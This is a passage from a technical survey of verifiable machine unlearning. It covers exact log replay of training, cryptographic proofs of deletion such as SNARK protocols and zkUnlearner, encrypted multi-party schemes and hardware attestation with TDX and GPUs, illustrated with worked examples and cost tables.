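| Field | Bytes | Use during replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the ordered record identifiers | 8 | Checks that the right records are in the right order |
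| Random seed | 8 | Recreates the random numbers |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the update |
| Optimizer step | 4 | Shows which update the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects damage to the entry |

The log contains none of the training text. A separate file lists the full record identifiers, so the total storage is more than 32 bytes per microbatch. By the 2025 version's figures, the log itself takes up 25.6 MB for 800,000 entries, while a full checkpoint of a 1.3-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 GB.

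The order of the records matters because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one. In the earlier one-weight example, training on A and then B gave a weight of 3.5, but training on B and then A gives 5.5. Many training programs also use random numbers to switch off part of the network at each step. The program restarts its random number generators from a logged seed at every microbatch, so a deletion cannot change the random numbers used for later microbatches. It also takes the learning rate from the log. If it recalculated the rate from a count of completed updates, a skipped update would shift every later rate.

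Each checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages as well as the model's weights. The program updates the weights with AdamW, a common optimizer that bases these averages on past gradients and uses them to compute each update. For example, suppose a simpler optimizer adds 90% of its old average to 10% of the new gradient and moves the weight in proportion to the result. If two models have identical weights and the new gradient is 1, an old average of 0 becomes 0.1, while an old average of 1 stays at 1, so the weight moves ten times as far in the second model.

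### Giving deleted records zero weight

To delete a set of records, the provider does the following:

1. Make a copy of the training data that leaves out the deleted records.
2. Find the first update that used any of them, and load the latest checkpoint from before that update.
3. Replay the log from there. Wherever the identifier of a deleted record comes up, put a fixed dummy text in its place and give it zero weight.
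4. If an update has no retained records left, skip it.

The gradient for each update is

G = Σ_i w_i g_i

where g_i is the gradient from the text in position i, and w_i is 0 for a deleted record and 1 for a retained one. The program uses a sum because an average would change the contributions of the remaining records. Suppose four records have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6. In an average, each counts for a quarter, but if the provider deletes the last one, the other three count for a third each. In a sum, they still contribute 1, 2 and 3.

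Skipping the empty updates is also a choice, because AdamW can move the weights even when the gradient is zero. Its running averages still carry the effect of earlier gradients, and its weight decay shrinks the weights. Abdullah X notes that a provider could apply the empty updates instead, but that would define a different target.

The replay program checks each identifier against the deletion list before looking up the text, so it never needs the deleted content. The identifiers may stay in the log. If they are customer numbers, anyone who reads the log can still see whose data the provider used and later removed.

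### Evidence that the replay is exact

Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that followed the same deletion rules. The weights and the optimizer state matched bit for bit in every case:

| Model | Numbers in the model state | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162,322,944 | Four requests: 0.1% from early in the run, 1% from the middle, 1% from late, and 5% at random |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,775,208,960 | 5% at random |
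| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1,498,482,688 | 400 of 4,000 TOFU examples |

Replays with nothing deleted also reproduced the original results exactly. All these runs used a single graphics processor and fixed software versions.

The replay could not have used the deleted texts, because its copy of the data did not contain them. If the comparison run had used one by mistake, its weights would almost certainly have differed from the replay's. But a match does not rule out influence that was already in the starting checkpoint, since both sets of weights would contain it. The logged runs continued the training of existing public models, so the experiments provide no evidence about removing anything from those models' pretraining data.

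### One declared run among many

The weights match one declared run, in which the deleted records leave gaps and everything else stays in place. A provider could also remove the records and pack the remaining ones into new, full batches, which can produce different weights even though both runs exclude the same records. Suppose a weight starts at 0, and each update adds a tenth of the summed differences between the batch's records and the weight. The original batches are (A, B) and (C, D), with A = 10, C = 2 and D = 6. If the provider deletes B and leaves a gap, A moves the weight to 1, and then C and D move it to 1.6. If it instead repacks the remaining records as (A, C) and (D), the weight moves to 1.2 and then to 1.68.

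Repacking the remaining data gave different weights from leaving gaps in all four deletion cases on Pythia 160M. An honest provider that retrained on repacked data would therefore fail a bit-by-bit comparison with the replay, so the provider and the verifier have to agree on the target in advance. Abdullah X uses this result only to show that the two targets differ, not to argue that leaving gaps is the better definition of deletion.

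### How much of the run the provider must repeat

A replay has to start before the first deleted record and continue to the end of the run. If m deleted records are spread at random through a single pass over n records, the expected position of the first one is

(n + 1) / (m + 1)

For 400 deleted records out of 4,000, this is 4,001 / 401, or about the tenth record. The provider would reach it after about 0.25% of the run and would have to repeat nearly everything. It is even worse with several passes, because every deleted record already appears in the first one. These are the expected shares of the run from the first deleted record onwards:

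| Deleted records out of 4,000 | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 98.2% |
| 40 | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| 400 | 99.75% | 99.95% |

The Llama run made five passes. The replay is usually slightly longer than these figures, because the last usable checkpoint may be some steps before the first deleted record. Replay saves a lot of computation only when all the deleted records appear late in the run, for example because the provider trained on one customer's files last.

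For a scattered request, a provider could retrain from the starting checkpoint with about the same amount of compute. Replay's advantage over ordinary retraining is that it produces weights a verifier can check exactly. The provider can reduce the total compute by collecting several requests for one replay, but the people who asked for deletion would have to wait longer.

### The signed manifest and the audit gate

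The 2025 version described a larger system. After a request, it would search for near-duplicates of the deleted records and add them to the forget set. A control program would then choose among four methods:

- **Adapter deletion:** remove an adapter if the data affected only that adapter.
- **Revert:** undo the most recent updates with stored patches.
- **Quick edit:** for urgent requests, move the weights in a direction that raises the loss on the forget set, then train briefly on the retain set.
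- **Replay:** repeat the training from a clean checkpoint, if none of the other methods is suitable or passes the tests.

The patches can avoid the rounding errors that make it hard to subtract a merged adapter. Each one records which bits of the weights changed in an update. If four bits went from 1001 to 1011, the patch is 0010, and flipping the marked bit restores 1001 exactly. But reverting an update also removes what the model learned from every other record in it. The published rule also allows a revert if any of the deleted records appeared in a recent update, even if others appeared before the stored patches begin. The revert would leave the influence of those earlier records in place.

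After each method, the system would run membership inference tests, check whether the model could still reproduce deleted passages or planted canaries, and measure its general performance. If the model failed a test after one of the faster methods, the system would run a full replay. The provider could release the new model only if that model passed the tests.

This gate could block a perfect deletion. In the small experiment where the retrained model failed the membership test, the replayed model also failed, with an AUC of 0.423, and the system has no other method to try after a replay. The models were also poor subjects for a leakage test because they had learned so little that they had hardly anything to leak. Their perplexity on the retain set was about 45,000, close to random guessing with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

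The system would add an entry to a signed manifest for every request. The entry would summarize the forget set and list the method, the test results and identifiers for the resulting files. A verifier could see from the entry whether the provider had used an exact method or the quick edit, which is approximate, but the signature would not guarantee that the entry was true.

Most of this was designed but not built. The prototype implemented the core replay mechanism but not the full control program. The main experiment used a tiny version of GPT-2 and 2,009 synthetic records, and the exact match came from a replay of only two updates. The accompanying code, zepharaai's *Deterministic Right-to-Forget (RTF) Microbenchmark*, runs on an ordinary Windows computer without a graphics processor.

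### Why the later version claims less

The August 2026 version has much stronger evidence for exact replay and limits its claims to what that evidence supports. The 2025 version described the result as the weights that training on the retain set would give, and mentioned only in an appendix that repacking could change those weights. The 2026 version includes the declared run in its definition of deletion.

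The later version also describes replay time more realistically. It acknowledges that deleting records scattered through the training run can require replaying almost all of it. The 2025 version put the longest possible replay at the time between two checkpoints, which is correct only if the first deleted record appeared after the last checkpoint.

Abdullah X also measured how the Llama models answered questions about the deleted TOFU examples, but drew no conclusion about the deletion's effect on their behaviour because the experiment lacked two baselines. It had no behaviour scores from before the fine-tuning and no matching model trained locally on only the retained examples. The publicly available model trained on only those examples came from a different training run.

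### Why the hardware has to match

The provider has to start logging when training begins and keep a clean checkpoint, so it generally cannot use this method on a model it has already trained in the usual way. It also needs to run the replay on the same hardware and software as the original training. Abdullah X used PyTorch, and *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in PyTorch's documentation, warns that results may differ between releases and platforms, even with identical random seeds.

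In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same model on three types of graphics processor with the same software, seeds and settings, and got different results. The differences again came from the order of addition. They removed them by calculating with extra digits, rounding regularly, and logging which way they rounded values near a rounding boundary, so that an auditor with another processor could copy those choices. The method gave exact matches for an image classifier and for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

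The scheme also helps settle disputes. The provider and the auditor each save hashes of the weights throughout training. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes at the midpoint, then keep halving the range until they find the first step on which they disagree. For a run of 80,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then has to rerun only that step.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the arithmetic itself the same on every machine by forcing processors of different makes to add numbers in one fixed order. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that many volunteers can each check a small part of the run on ordinary computers. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, not counting the time for the hashes.

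*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by using the fact that the order of addition does not matter if no rounding takes place. The method uses 4-bit numbers in training, because their products are simple enough that the processor can usually add them exactly. A program checks when this is the case and recalculates the other sums exactly. In tests of 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA processors. With larger inputs, steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training.

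A provider that can keep the same hardware needs only repeatable results on that hardware. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly make repeatable training standard practice, although the repeatable version of one central operation can process up to 37.9% less data in the same time. These companies may therefore already have part of what log replay requires.

### What an outsider still has to trust

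Two matching hashes in a provider's report prove little, because the provider could have copied one from the other. To check the match, an outsider has to run the replay, which requires the starting checkpoint, the log, the retained data and compatible hardware.

The outsider also needs a reason to believe that the log describes the real training run. The checksums detect accidental damage, but a provider that rewrites the log can calculate new ones. Cheating would be harder if the provider had given someone else a hash of the log before the deletion request. The outsider could also replay the log without deleting anything and check whether this reproduces the original model. A forged log would be unlikely to pass this exact test, though nobody has ruled out the possibility.

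Even with a genuine log, the outsider has to trust that the starting checkpoint is clean and that the provider serves the new model. Log replay also creates more copies to destroy, because every checkpoint saved after the model trained on the first deleted record contains that record's influence. If the provider used stored patches to revert the model, it has to delete those too, because anyone with the patches could reapply them to recover the old weights.

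Donaghy and colleagues could invite anyone to check their run because they published all of its data. A hospital or company with confidential records cannot publish them, so an outsider would need a proof of the computation that does not require rerunning it.

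## Cryptographic proofs that a deletion procedure was run

A provider with confidential data can run the deletion itself, publish commitments to the data and the weights, and attach a SNARK proving that the new weights came from the committed data. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a deletion protocol on this idea. It requires a proof for every change to the model, starting before the first record arrives, because three simpler protocols fail. Showing users the weights and the data is not enough, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Proving only the deletion step doesn't rule out that the provider lied about how it trained the model beforehand. A provider that proves both steps can still put the record back in the next round of training.

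### From the first record to the deletion

The provider and the users first agree on three programs. One sets up the model, one trains it on new records and one deletes records. The provider then keeps two lists of hashes, one for the records in the training set and one for the deleted records. After every change, it publishes a commitment made of four digests: one for the model, one for each list, and one for any working data the programs need. The protocol runs as follows:

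1. The provider sets up the model with both lists empty and proves that it did so.
2. Users send in records. The provider trains on them, adds their hashes to the training list and publishes a new commitment. A SNARK proves that it ran the agreed training program on these records, that none of them is on the deleted list, and that the deleted list has not changed.
3. A user asks the provider to delete a record.
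4. The provider runs the agreed deletion program, moves the record's hash from the training list to the deleted list and publishes another commitment. A SNARK proves that it carried out these operations correctly and took nothing off the deleted list.
5. The provider sends the user a receipt, which shows that the record is on the deleted list.
6. The user checks the SNARK and the receipt against the published commitments.

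The receipt relies on a hash chain. Suppose the deleted list starts with a fixed value s, and the provider deletes Alice's record, with hash a, and then Bob's, with hash b. The published digest of the list is

H(H(s, a), b)

where H is the hash function. The provider sends Alice s and b. She computes a from her own record, applies H twice and compares the result with the published digest. A match shows that her record is on the deleted list, and the SNARKs show that no record is on both lists, so hers is not in the training set.

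Users see only hashes and proofs, never the model or each other's data. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave a formal definition of privacy to later work. A hash protects a record only if there are too many possible records for someone to try them all.

### What the security definition promises

Security is defined as a game that a dishonest provider wins if its series of commitments and proofs passes every check even though a record it deleted in one round is back in the training set in a later round. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a provider with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning, as long as the SNARK is secure and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

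This promise depends on somebody checking every later update. If nobody did, the provider could delete Alice's record in March and train on it again in April. Alice doesn't have to keep checking herself, because each proof of training covers the whole deleted list. The designers consider it enough if a majority of honest users keep checking, or if a trusted auditor checks for them. In practice, users would also need a way to report an invalid proof and have the provider penalised.

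The definition does not require the deletion program to remove the record's influence. It leaves users and providers to agree on a suitable program. The designers' experiments include amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts a record's logged updates. In the earlier one-weight example, a proof of this deletion would correctly certify the resulting weight of −1.5, even though retraining gave 1.

### What the proofs cost

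Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on a server with two processors and 256 GB of memory. Each model made three passes over 100 synthetic records with ten features each:

| Model | Time to prove training | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
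| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these models has only about 50 weights. To prove a computation, the provider has to rewrite it as a list of small equations. Training the linear model takes several thousand multiplications, but its proof has about 8 million equations, partly because it also covers the hashing. Proving time grew in proportion to the size of the dataset.

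They also deleted ten records from the linear model. Proving the deletion took 4 minutes 58 seconds with full retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning, and 53 seconds with a method that raises the loss on the deleted records. Amnesiac unlearning only subtracts logged updates, but the provider also has to prove that those updates are the original ones. The receipts took less than a second. The two approximate methods were faster to prove than full retraining, which gives a provider a reason to choose a method that removes less of the data's influence.

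Verification was slow because the designers used a version of the proof system in which checking takes longer for larger computations. Another version cut verification time to less than a second after about 8 minutes of one-time preparation, but the provider then needed about 34 minutes to prove the training. An ordinary computer could train this linear model in a fraction of a second, so the proof saves the user no computation, but it lets them check the result without seeing anyone else's data.

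### Switching records off

*zkUnlearner* proves full retraining without changing the dataset. The provider commits to all the records once and gives each one a bit, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes. Every training step then uses the average gradient

G = (1/n) Σ_i b_i g_i, with n = Σ_i b_i

where g_i is the gradient from record i and b_i is its bit. Suppose three records have gradients of 2, 4 and 9, with an average of 5. Setting the third bit to 0 changes the average to (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, as if the third record had never been there.

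The provider can also assign a bit to each number within a record, for example to remove the pixels that show a face and keep the rest of the photograph. To correct a wrong label, the provider uses the bits to mark which digits of the label to flip. If a classifier encodes "dog" as 100 and "fox" as 010, flipping the first two digits turns one label into the other.

Each new set of bits is combined with the previous set to stop the provider from switching a record back on. A bit stays at 1 only if it is 1 in both sets. Each data owner checks and signs the commitment to the bits for their own data. Other people cannot see which records the provider removed, or how many. *zkUnlearner* criticises the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues for revealing both.

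Keeping the dataset fixed also keeps the list of equations the same after every deletion, which avoids repeating a preparation step called a trusted setup. Groth16, the proof system used here, needs a new setup for each new list of equations. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from a setup can forge proofs, so the provider should not carry it out alone.

### Limiting the choice of batches

A valid proof alone does not rule out the substitution described earlier, in which the provider actually trains on a batch chosen to imitate one that contained the deleted record. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the seed for random choices is a public parameter, but the provider may be the one who sets it.

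*zkUnlearner* instead selects the batches with a verifiable random function. The provider uses a secret key to turn an input into a number that looks random, and anyone can use an accompanying proof to check that the number is correct. If the provider deletes one record from a dataset of 256, it could form about 270 quadrillion different batches of ten from the rest. The random function limits it to 26 of them in each pass through the data, and the provider cannot choose which.

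The provider must also be unable to choose the key or the input after seeing which batches they produce. Otherwise, a dishonest participant could try one seed after another until the result suits it, as Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues warn in *VeriDP*, which proves that training used the required random noise. Even with fair batches, *zkUnlearner* does not prove that the chance of a close match is negligible, because that chance depends on the model, the data and how close the match has to be.

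The experiments measured a single training step with a batch of 50 records. On an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory, the proof took 0.37 seconds for a linear model with four features and 0.94 seconds for a network with about 40 weights. Verification took 0.2 seconds and the trusted setup took 8.9 seconds. The proof was 192 bytes. The bits added 1.6% to the number of equations for the linear model and 0.17% for the network. Proving time grows with the number of steps, so 1,000 steps of the network would take about 16 minutes, while verification time and proof size stay the same.

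### A phone that proves an edit

Proving that a larger model was retrained takes too much computation, so *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximate edit that takes little computation to prove. In the paper's setting, a company sends a model to its customers' phones, and each phone trains its copy further on the customer's private data. The company later has to remove some of its own training data from every copy. Each phone carries out the edit and proves that it did, and the company checks the proof without seeing the customer's model.

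The company begins by estimating how much the loss on the forget set would rise if a weight were set to zero:

score = −gθ + ½cθ²

Here θ is the weight, g is the slope of the forget-set loss at that weight, and c is its curvature. A weight of 2 with a slope of −0.5 and a curvature of 1 has a score of 1 + 2 = 3. The company scores the weights in its original model and publishes a list of those with the highest scores. In the image model, the list contained 4% of the weights in certain layers.

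The phone sets the listed weights to zero, then adjusts the others to limit the damage to its performance on the customer's data. For this it uses a matrix C, which describes how the loss on that data curves. Suppose the model has two weights, and C has 2 in both diagonal positions and 1 in the other two. The first weight is 1, so setting it to zero changes it by −1. The best change to the second weight, δ, satisfies

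1 · (−1) + 2 · δ = 0

which gives δ = 0.5. The proof only has to show that the listed weights are zero and that the changes satisfy equations of this kind. It does not have to repeat any training.

The equations take C from the phone's own commitment, but they do not show that the phone calculated it from real data. If a dishonest phone replaced the two 1s in the example with −1s, the equation would give δ = −0.5, and the proof would still be valid. The listed weights would be zero either way, but the phone would have some control over the remaining weights. Maheri and colleagues also assume that the phone has already committed to its real model, for instance with a separate proof of training.

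The first test of the edit used a vision transformer image classifier and a forget set of 33,600 photographs. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, compared with 50.1% for a retrained model. Accuracy on the customer's data was 81.0% before the edit, 74.3% after setting the listed weights to zero, and 80.9% after the adjustment.

A membership inference test had an AUC of 0.502 after the edit, but this is weak evidence of deletion because the AUC was only 0.54 before it. The earlier figure is also surprisingly low. If the original model was right on 89.5% of the forget set and about 50% of similar unseen photographs, a test that only checked whether each answer was correct would have had an AUC of about 0.70.

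The language-model experiment used OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters. Maheri and colleagues fine-tuned it on program code in Scala, C, C++ and Java, then personalised it on code in another language, Rust. The forget set was a small part of the Scala code:

| Model | Accuracy, forget set | Perplexity, forget set | Accuracy, Rust | Perplexity, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 65.3% | 6.89 | 77.4% | 3.16 |
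| Listed weights set to zero | 61.9% | 10.85 | 71.6% | 3.44 |
| Full edit | 61.8% | 10.62 | 75.6% | 3.20 |
| Retrained | 61.5% | 10.53 | 77.3% | 3.28 |

The edited model came close to the retrained one on the forget set. The adjustment recovered 4.0 of the 5.8 percentage points of accuracy lost on Rust, which the paper reports as about 70% recovery. These results are averages over many files, so the edited model could still retain strong traces of individual files.

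For the image model, generating the proof took about two hours on a machine with 32 virtual processors and used less than 1 GB of memory. The company needed ten minutes to check it. The proof was about 400 MB, roughly as large as the model. The researchers estimated that proving full retraining would have taken 25 million hours, or more than 2,800 years.

### Execution and effect

Maheri and colleagues state that a valid proof shows only that the phone carried out the prescribed edit. They use experiments to judge whether the edit made the model forget. If the company published a list of randomly chosen weights, the phone could produce an equally valid proof that it had set them to zero, but the forget set might still have nearly all of its influence on the model.

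A provider can also give evidence of the effect by proving that it ran a certified algorithm. In *VeriDP*, Abdolmaleki and colleagues do something similar for training with differential privacy. They prove that at every step the program limited the size of each record's gradient and added the required noise. They combine the steps into a single proof of 3 to 4 KB, which takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to verify however long the training was. A provider would have to adapt this to a deletion algorithm, and the combined evidence would be only as strong as the algorithm's ε.

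For some simple models, a verifier can instead check the weights that the deletion produced. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) limits their distance from a retrained reference that nobody has to compute. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, its slope is zero at the lowest point, which is where retraining would end up. The slope at the new weights θ therefore limits how far away the retrained weights θ* can be:

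‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖ / m

L is the loss on the retain set, and m is its smallest curvature. If the slope of L at the new weights is 0.002 and m is at least 0.1, the new weights are within 0.002/0.1 = 0.02 of the retrained ones. The method covers linear models with a penalty on large weights. It also covers the final layer of a larger model if the curvature of that layer's loss stays above a positive minimum, but it doesn't remove anything the earlier layers learned from the forget set.

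### The distance to large language models

Proving that a finished model gave a certain answer is much easier than proving how somebody trained it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often uses random numbers, and carries its state from one step to the next. Every step also includes a backward pass, which calculates the gradients, and an update to the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare the costs of several systems:

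| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million parameters | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | A whole private training run | 41,000 | 100 h | 100 h |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss on 512 tokens | 1.1 billion | 53 s | 0.42 s |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps for an image classifier with 10 million parameters would take about 102 days. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters and may train for far more steps. Liang and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot practically prove every backward pass at that scale.

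Fine-tuning with an adapter takes less work to prove, because the provider only has to prove weight updates for the adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a protocol in which the provider proves the calculations of every layer at each training step. The saving is limited because each step still runs through all the frozen layers, forwards to get the model's answer and backwards to get the adapter's gradients.

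*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs. Its system is meant to show that an adapter came from a public starting model and a committed dataset. The paper reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 16, with texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is about 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. At that speed, proving a 1,000-step run would take about five to nine hours, which would be practical for a company making an important deletion.

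These figures are uncertain until another group reproduces them, because they are far better than Kaizen's figure for a small image classifier, and Liang and colleagues still considered full proofs of language-model training impractical a year later. Even if the figures are right, Akgül and colleagues' proof covers only the fine-tuning. It can support a claim that an adapter was retrained without somebody's data, but not that the original model never used that data.

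Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving training out of the proof. The provider commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some texts, and the provider proves the model's loss on them without revealing its weights. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proofs for the smaller models were about 17 to 20 MiB. Each time is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations, run on artificial numbers, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

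An auditor could use this method to run a membership inference test on a confidential model and be sure that the provider had not made up the losses. Interpreting the result would still require a retrained reference model or suitable comparison texts. The provider also has to commit to its model before it sees the auditor's texts, so that it can't prepare the model for them. This precaution doesn't work well after a deletion request, because the provider already knows which records the auditor is likely to test. The auditor would do better to include reworded versions of those records and related texts that the request did not mention.

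### What a valid proof leaves open

A deleted record can still influence the model if a copy or near-copy remains in the training data. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, each listed hash is computed from a record and the name of the user who supplied it, so two hashes match only if the record and the name are both the same. If Alice and Bob upload the same photograph and Alice has hers deleted, Bob's copy remains and the proof is still valid. A dishonest provider could exploit this by entering a slightly altered copy of Alice's photograph under an invented name.

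*zkUnlearner* includes a check for such copies. At each training step, the provider proves whether any record in the batch produces nearly the same gradient as the deleted one. This took 0.62 seconds for a batch of 50 in the linear model. The check can also find records that look different but have the same effect on the model. How the provider should handle these matches is an open question. Deleting Bob's photograph may violate his rights, and if the provider always deleted close matches, someone could get other people's data removed by uploading copies and then requesting their deletion.

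A proof of fine-tuning, like a fine-tuning log, can also miss data that was never in the commitment, because it doesn't cover how the pretrained weights were trained. If the pretrained model had learned from a leaked copy of Alice's medical notes, it could still repeat them after a hospital proved that it had retrained its adapter without them. If the proof covers all of the training from random starting weights, unlisted data could not have affected the result, because the committed weights have to follow from the listed records.

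A provider can also prove a deletion on one model and serve another. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which a provider could solve by proving that each answer came from the committed model. Based on figures from Liang and colleagues, these proofs would add most of a minute of computation to a short text, even for a fairly small language model.

Proving a random sample of answers would take less computation than proving every one. If a provider used the old model for 5% of its answers, a verifier who demanded proofs for 100 randomly chosen answers would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. The provider would have to sign every answer when it sends it, before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. Trusted hardware could also make these checks need much less computation, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

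### The copy that the provider keeps

None of these proofs prevents the provider from keeping a copy of the old model or the deleted data. The provider can follow the protocol honestly, save the old files on another disk and use them later without any verifier seeing. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that proving secure erasure is difficult in itself. Maheri and colleagues exclude secure erasure from their guarantee and instead want the company to accept only predictions and updates tied to the committed new model.

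In *FHorgEt*, Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026) try to make such copies useless. In their system, a group of servers handles training, deletions and users' queries, and the data must stay confidential throughout. The system uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs.

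In a simplified example of splitting information among servers, a weight of 42 is stored as two numbers that add up to 42. One server holds a random number, 1,317, and another holds −1,275. Neither server can work out the weight from its own number. If the weight changes to 30 after a deletion, the servers get new random numbers that add up to 30. The first server may keep its old 1,317, but it can't recover the old weight unless the second server also kept its old number and shares it.

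The guarantee therefore requires at least one honest server. If all the operators colluded, they could combine what their servers hold and recover the old model or the data. It would make little sense for one company to run all the servers, and users would need a reason to believe the operators won't collude, for example because they are competitors or answer to different authorities.

The basic version also assumes that every server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. This is a weaker defence than the SNARK protocols offer, since those account for a provider that breaks the protocol. Balbás and colleagues say that standard techniques can extend their system to servers that do so.

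In a prototype, deletion added little overhead to training on encrypted data. But such training is far slower than ordinary training, so it is not yet practical for large language models. A provider would also have to use the system from the start, because encrypting a model later does not affect readable copies that already exist.

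## Hardware attestation of training and audits

Cryptographic proofs of training are too slow for large language models. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run ordinary training software, which is much faster than generating such a proof, and the chip then signs a report identifying the program that ran. A verifier who accepts the report has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, in practice, anyone with physical access to the machine.

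### How remote attestation works

Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX isolate a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine from the company that runs the server. People loosely call both kinds enclaves. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave:

1. **Measurement.** When the server loads the program, trusted firmware computes a digest of it, called the measurement.
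2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Report.** The program gives the chip a short piece of data, at most 64 bytes on TDX. This is usually a digest of the challenge and the program's results. The chip puts it in a report together with the measurement.
4. **Signature.** A protected component signs the report with a key that the rest of the server's software cannot read. On TDX, this component is a small Intel program called the quoting enclave.
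5. **Check.** The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip with acceptable firmware. It then looks for its own challenge and the measurement it expected.

The challenge stops a provider from passing off an old report as new. The verifier can determine which measurement to expect by compiling the program from published source code and computing its digest.

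Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, suggests thinking of the result of attestation as a certificate that data came from software with a particular hash. Whether the data is true depends on the software. A program that writes "40 records deleted" without deleting anything would get an equally valid signature, but its hash would differ from that of a program that did delete the records. The verifier, or someone it trusts, therefore has to read the code.

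The check can also fail for an honest provider. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service that runs one company's private adapter on another company's confidential prompts. Each company checks the enclave before sending its secrets. When an automatic update changed three entries in the machine's startup log, the check failed even though the hardware was genuine and up to date. Someone has to approve the new values after every such change.

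Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU). In the same experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model produced about 2 tokens per second on the TDX processor and 72 on an attested GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current hardware extends the protection to the GPU: the GPU produces its own signed report, the connection between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both chips' reports pass.

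### PAL\*M on a processor and a GPU

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU to attest what happens to a large model over its lifecycle. It follows Laminator, an earlier system for small classifiers in SGX. According to Asokan, Laminator added at most 0.32% to training time, but SGX cannot run large generative models efficiently. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel also plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX.

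For each operation, PAL\*M signs the hashes of what went in and what came out:

| Operation | What the report ties together |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The original dataset and the processed one |
| Dataset statistics | A dataset and the distribution of some attribute in it |
| Training | Dataset, settings, architecture, tokenizer and resulting model |
| Fine-tuning or compression | Starting model, method, settings, any adapter or data, and resulting model |
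| Evaluation | Model, test data and score |
| Answering | Model, question, answer and, in a chat, the conversation so far |

A verifier can link these reports without seeing the model or the data. If the hash of the new model in the fine-tuning report matches the hash of the tested model in an evaluation report, the score belongs to that model. PAL\*M requests the signature only after the operation has finished, so the report covers the results as well as the program the server loaded.

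Measuring the dataset is harder than measuring the program. If the data fits in the enclave's memory, PAL\*M loads it, hashes it once and trains on that copy. Larger datasets stay on a disk that the provider controls, so the provider could show one version for hashing and another for training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Programs usually read records in random order, so the combined hash must not depend on the order:

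H(D) = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · … · h(dₙ, n) mod p

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns the record and its position into a number, and p is a prime with 2,048 bits. Suppose p is only 101 and three records have the values 12, 7 and 30. Multiplied in any order, they give 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. If the provider swaps the second record for one with the value 8, the remainder changes to 52. Including the position also exposes a provider that returns the wrong record for a requested position. The method assumes that the program reads every record exactly once.

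These are the running times with and without PAL\*M. The last column is the extra time as a share of the original:

| Operation | Without | With | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
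| Chat of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |
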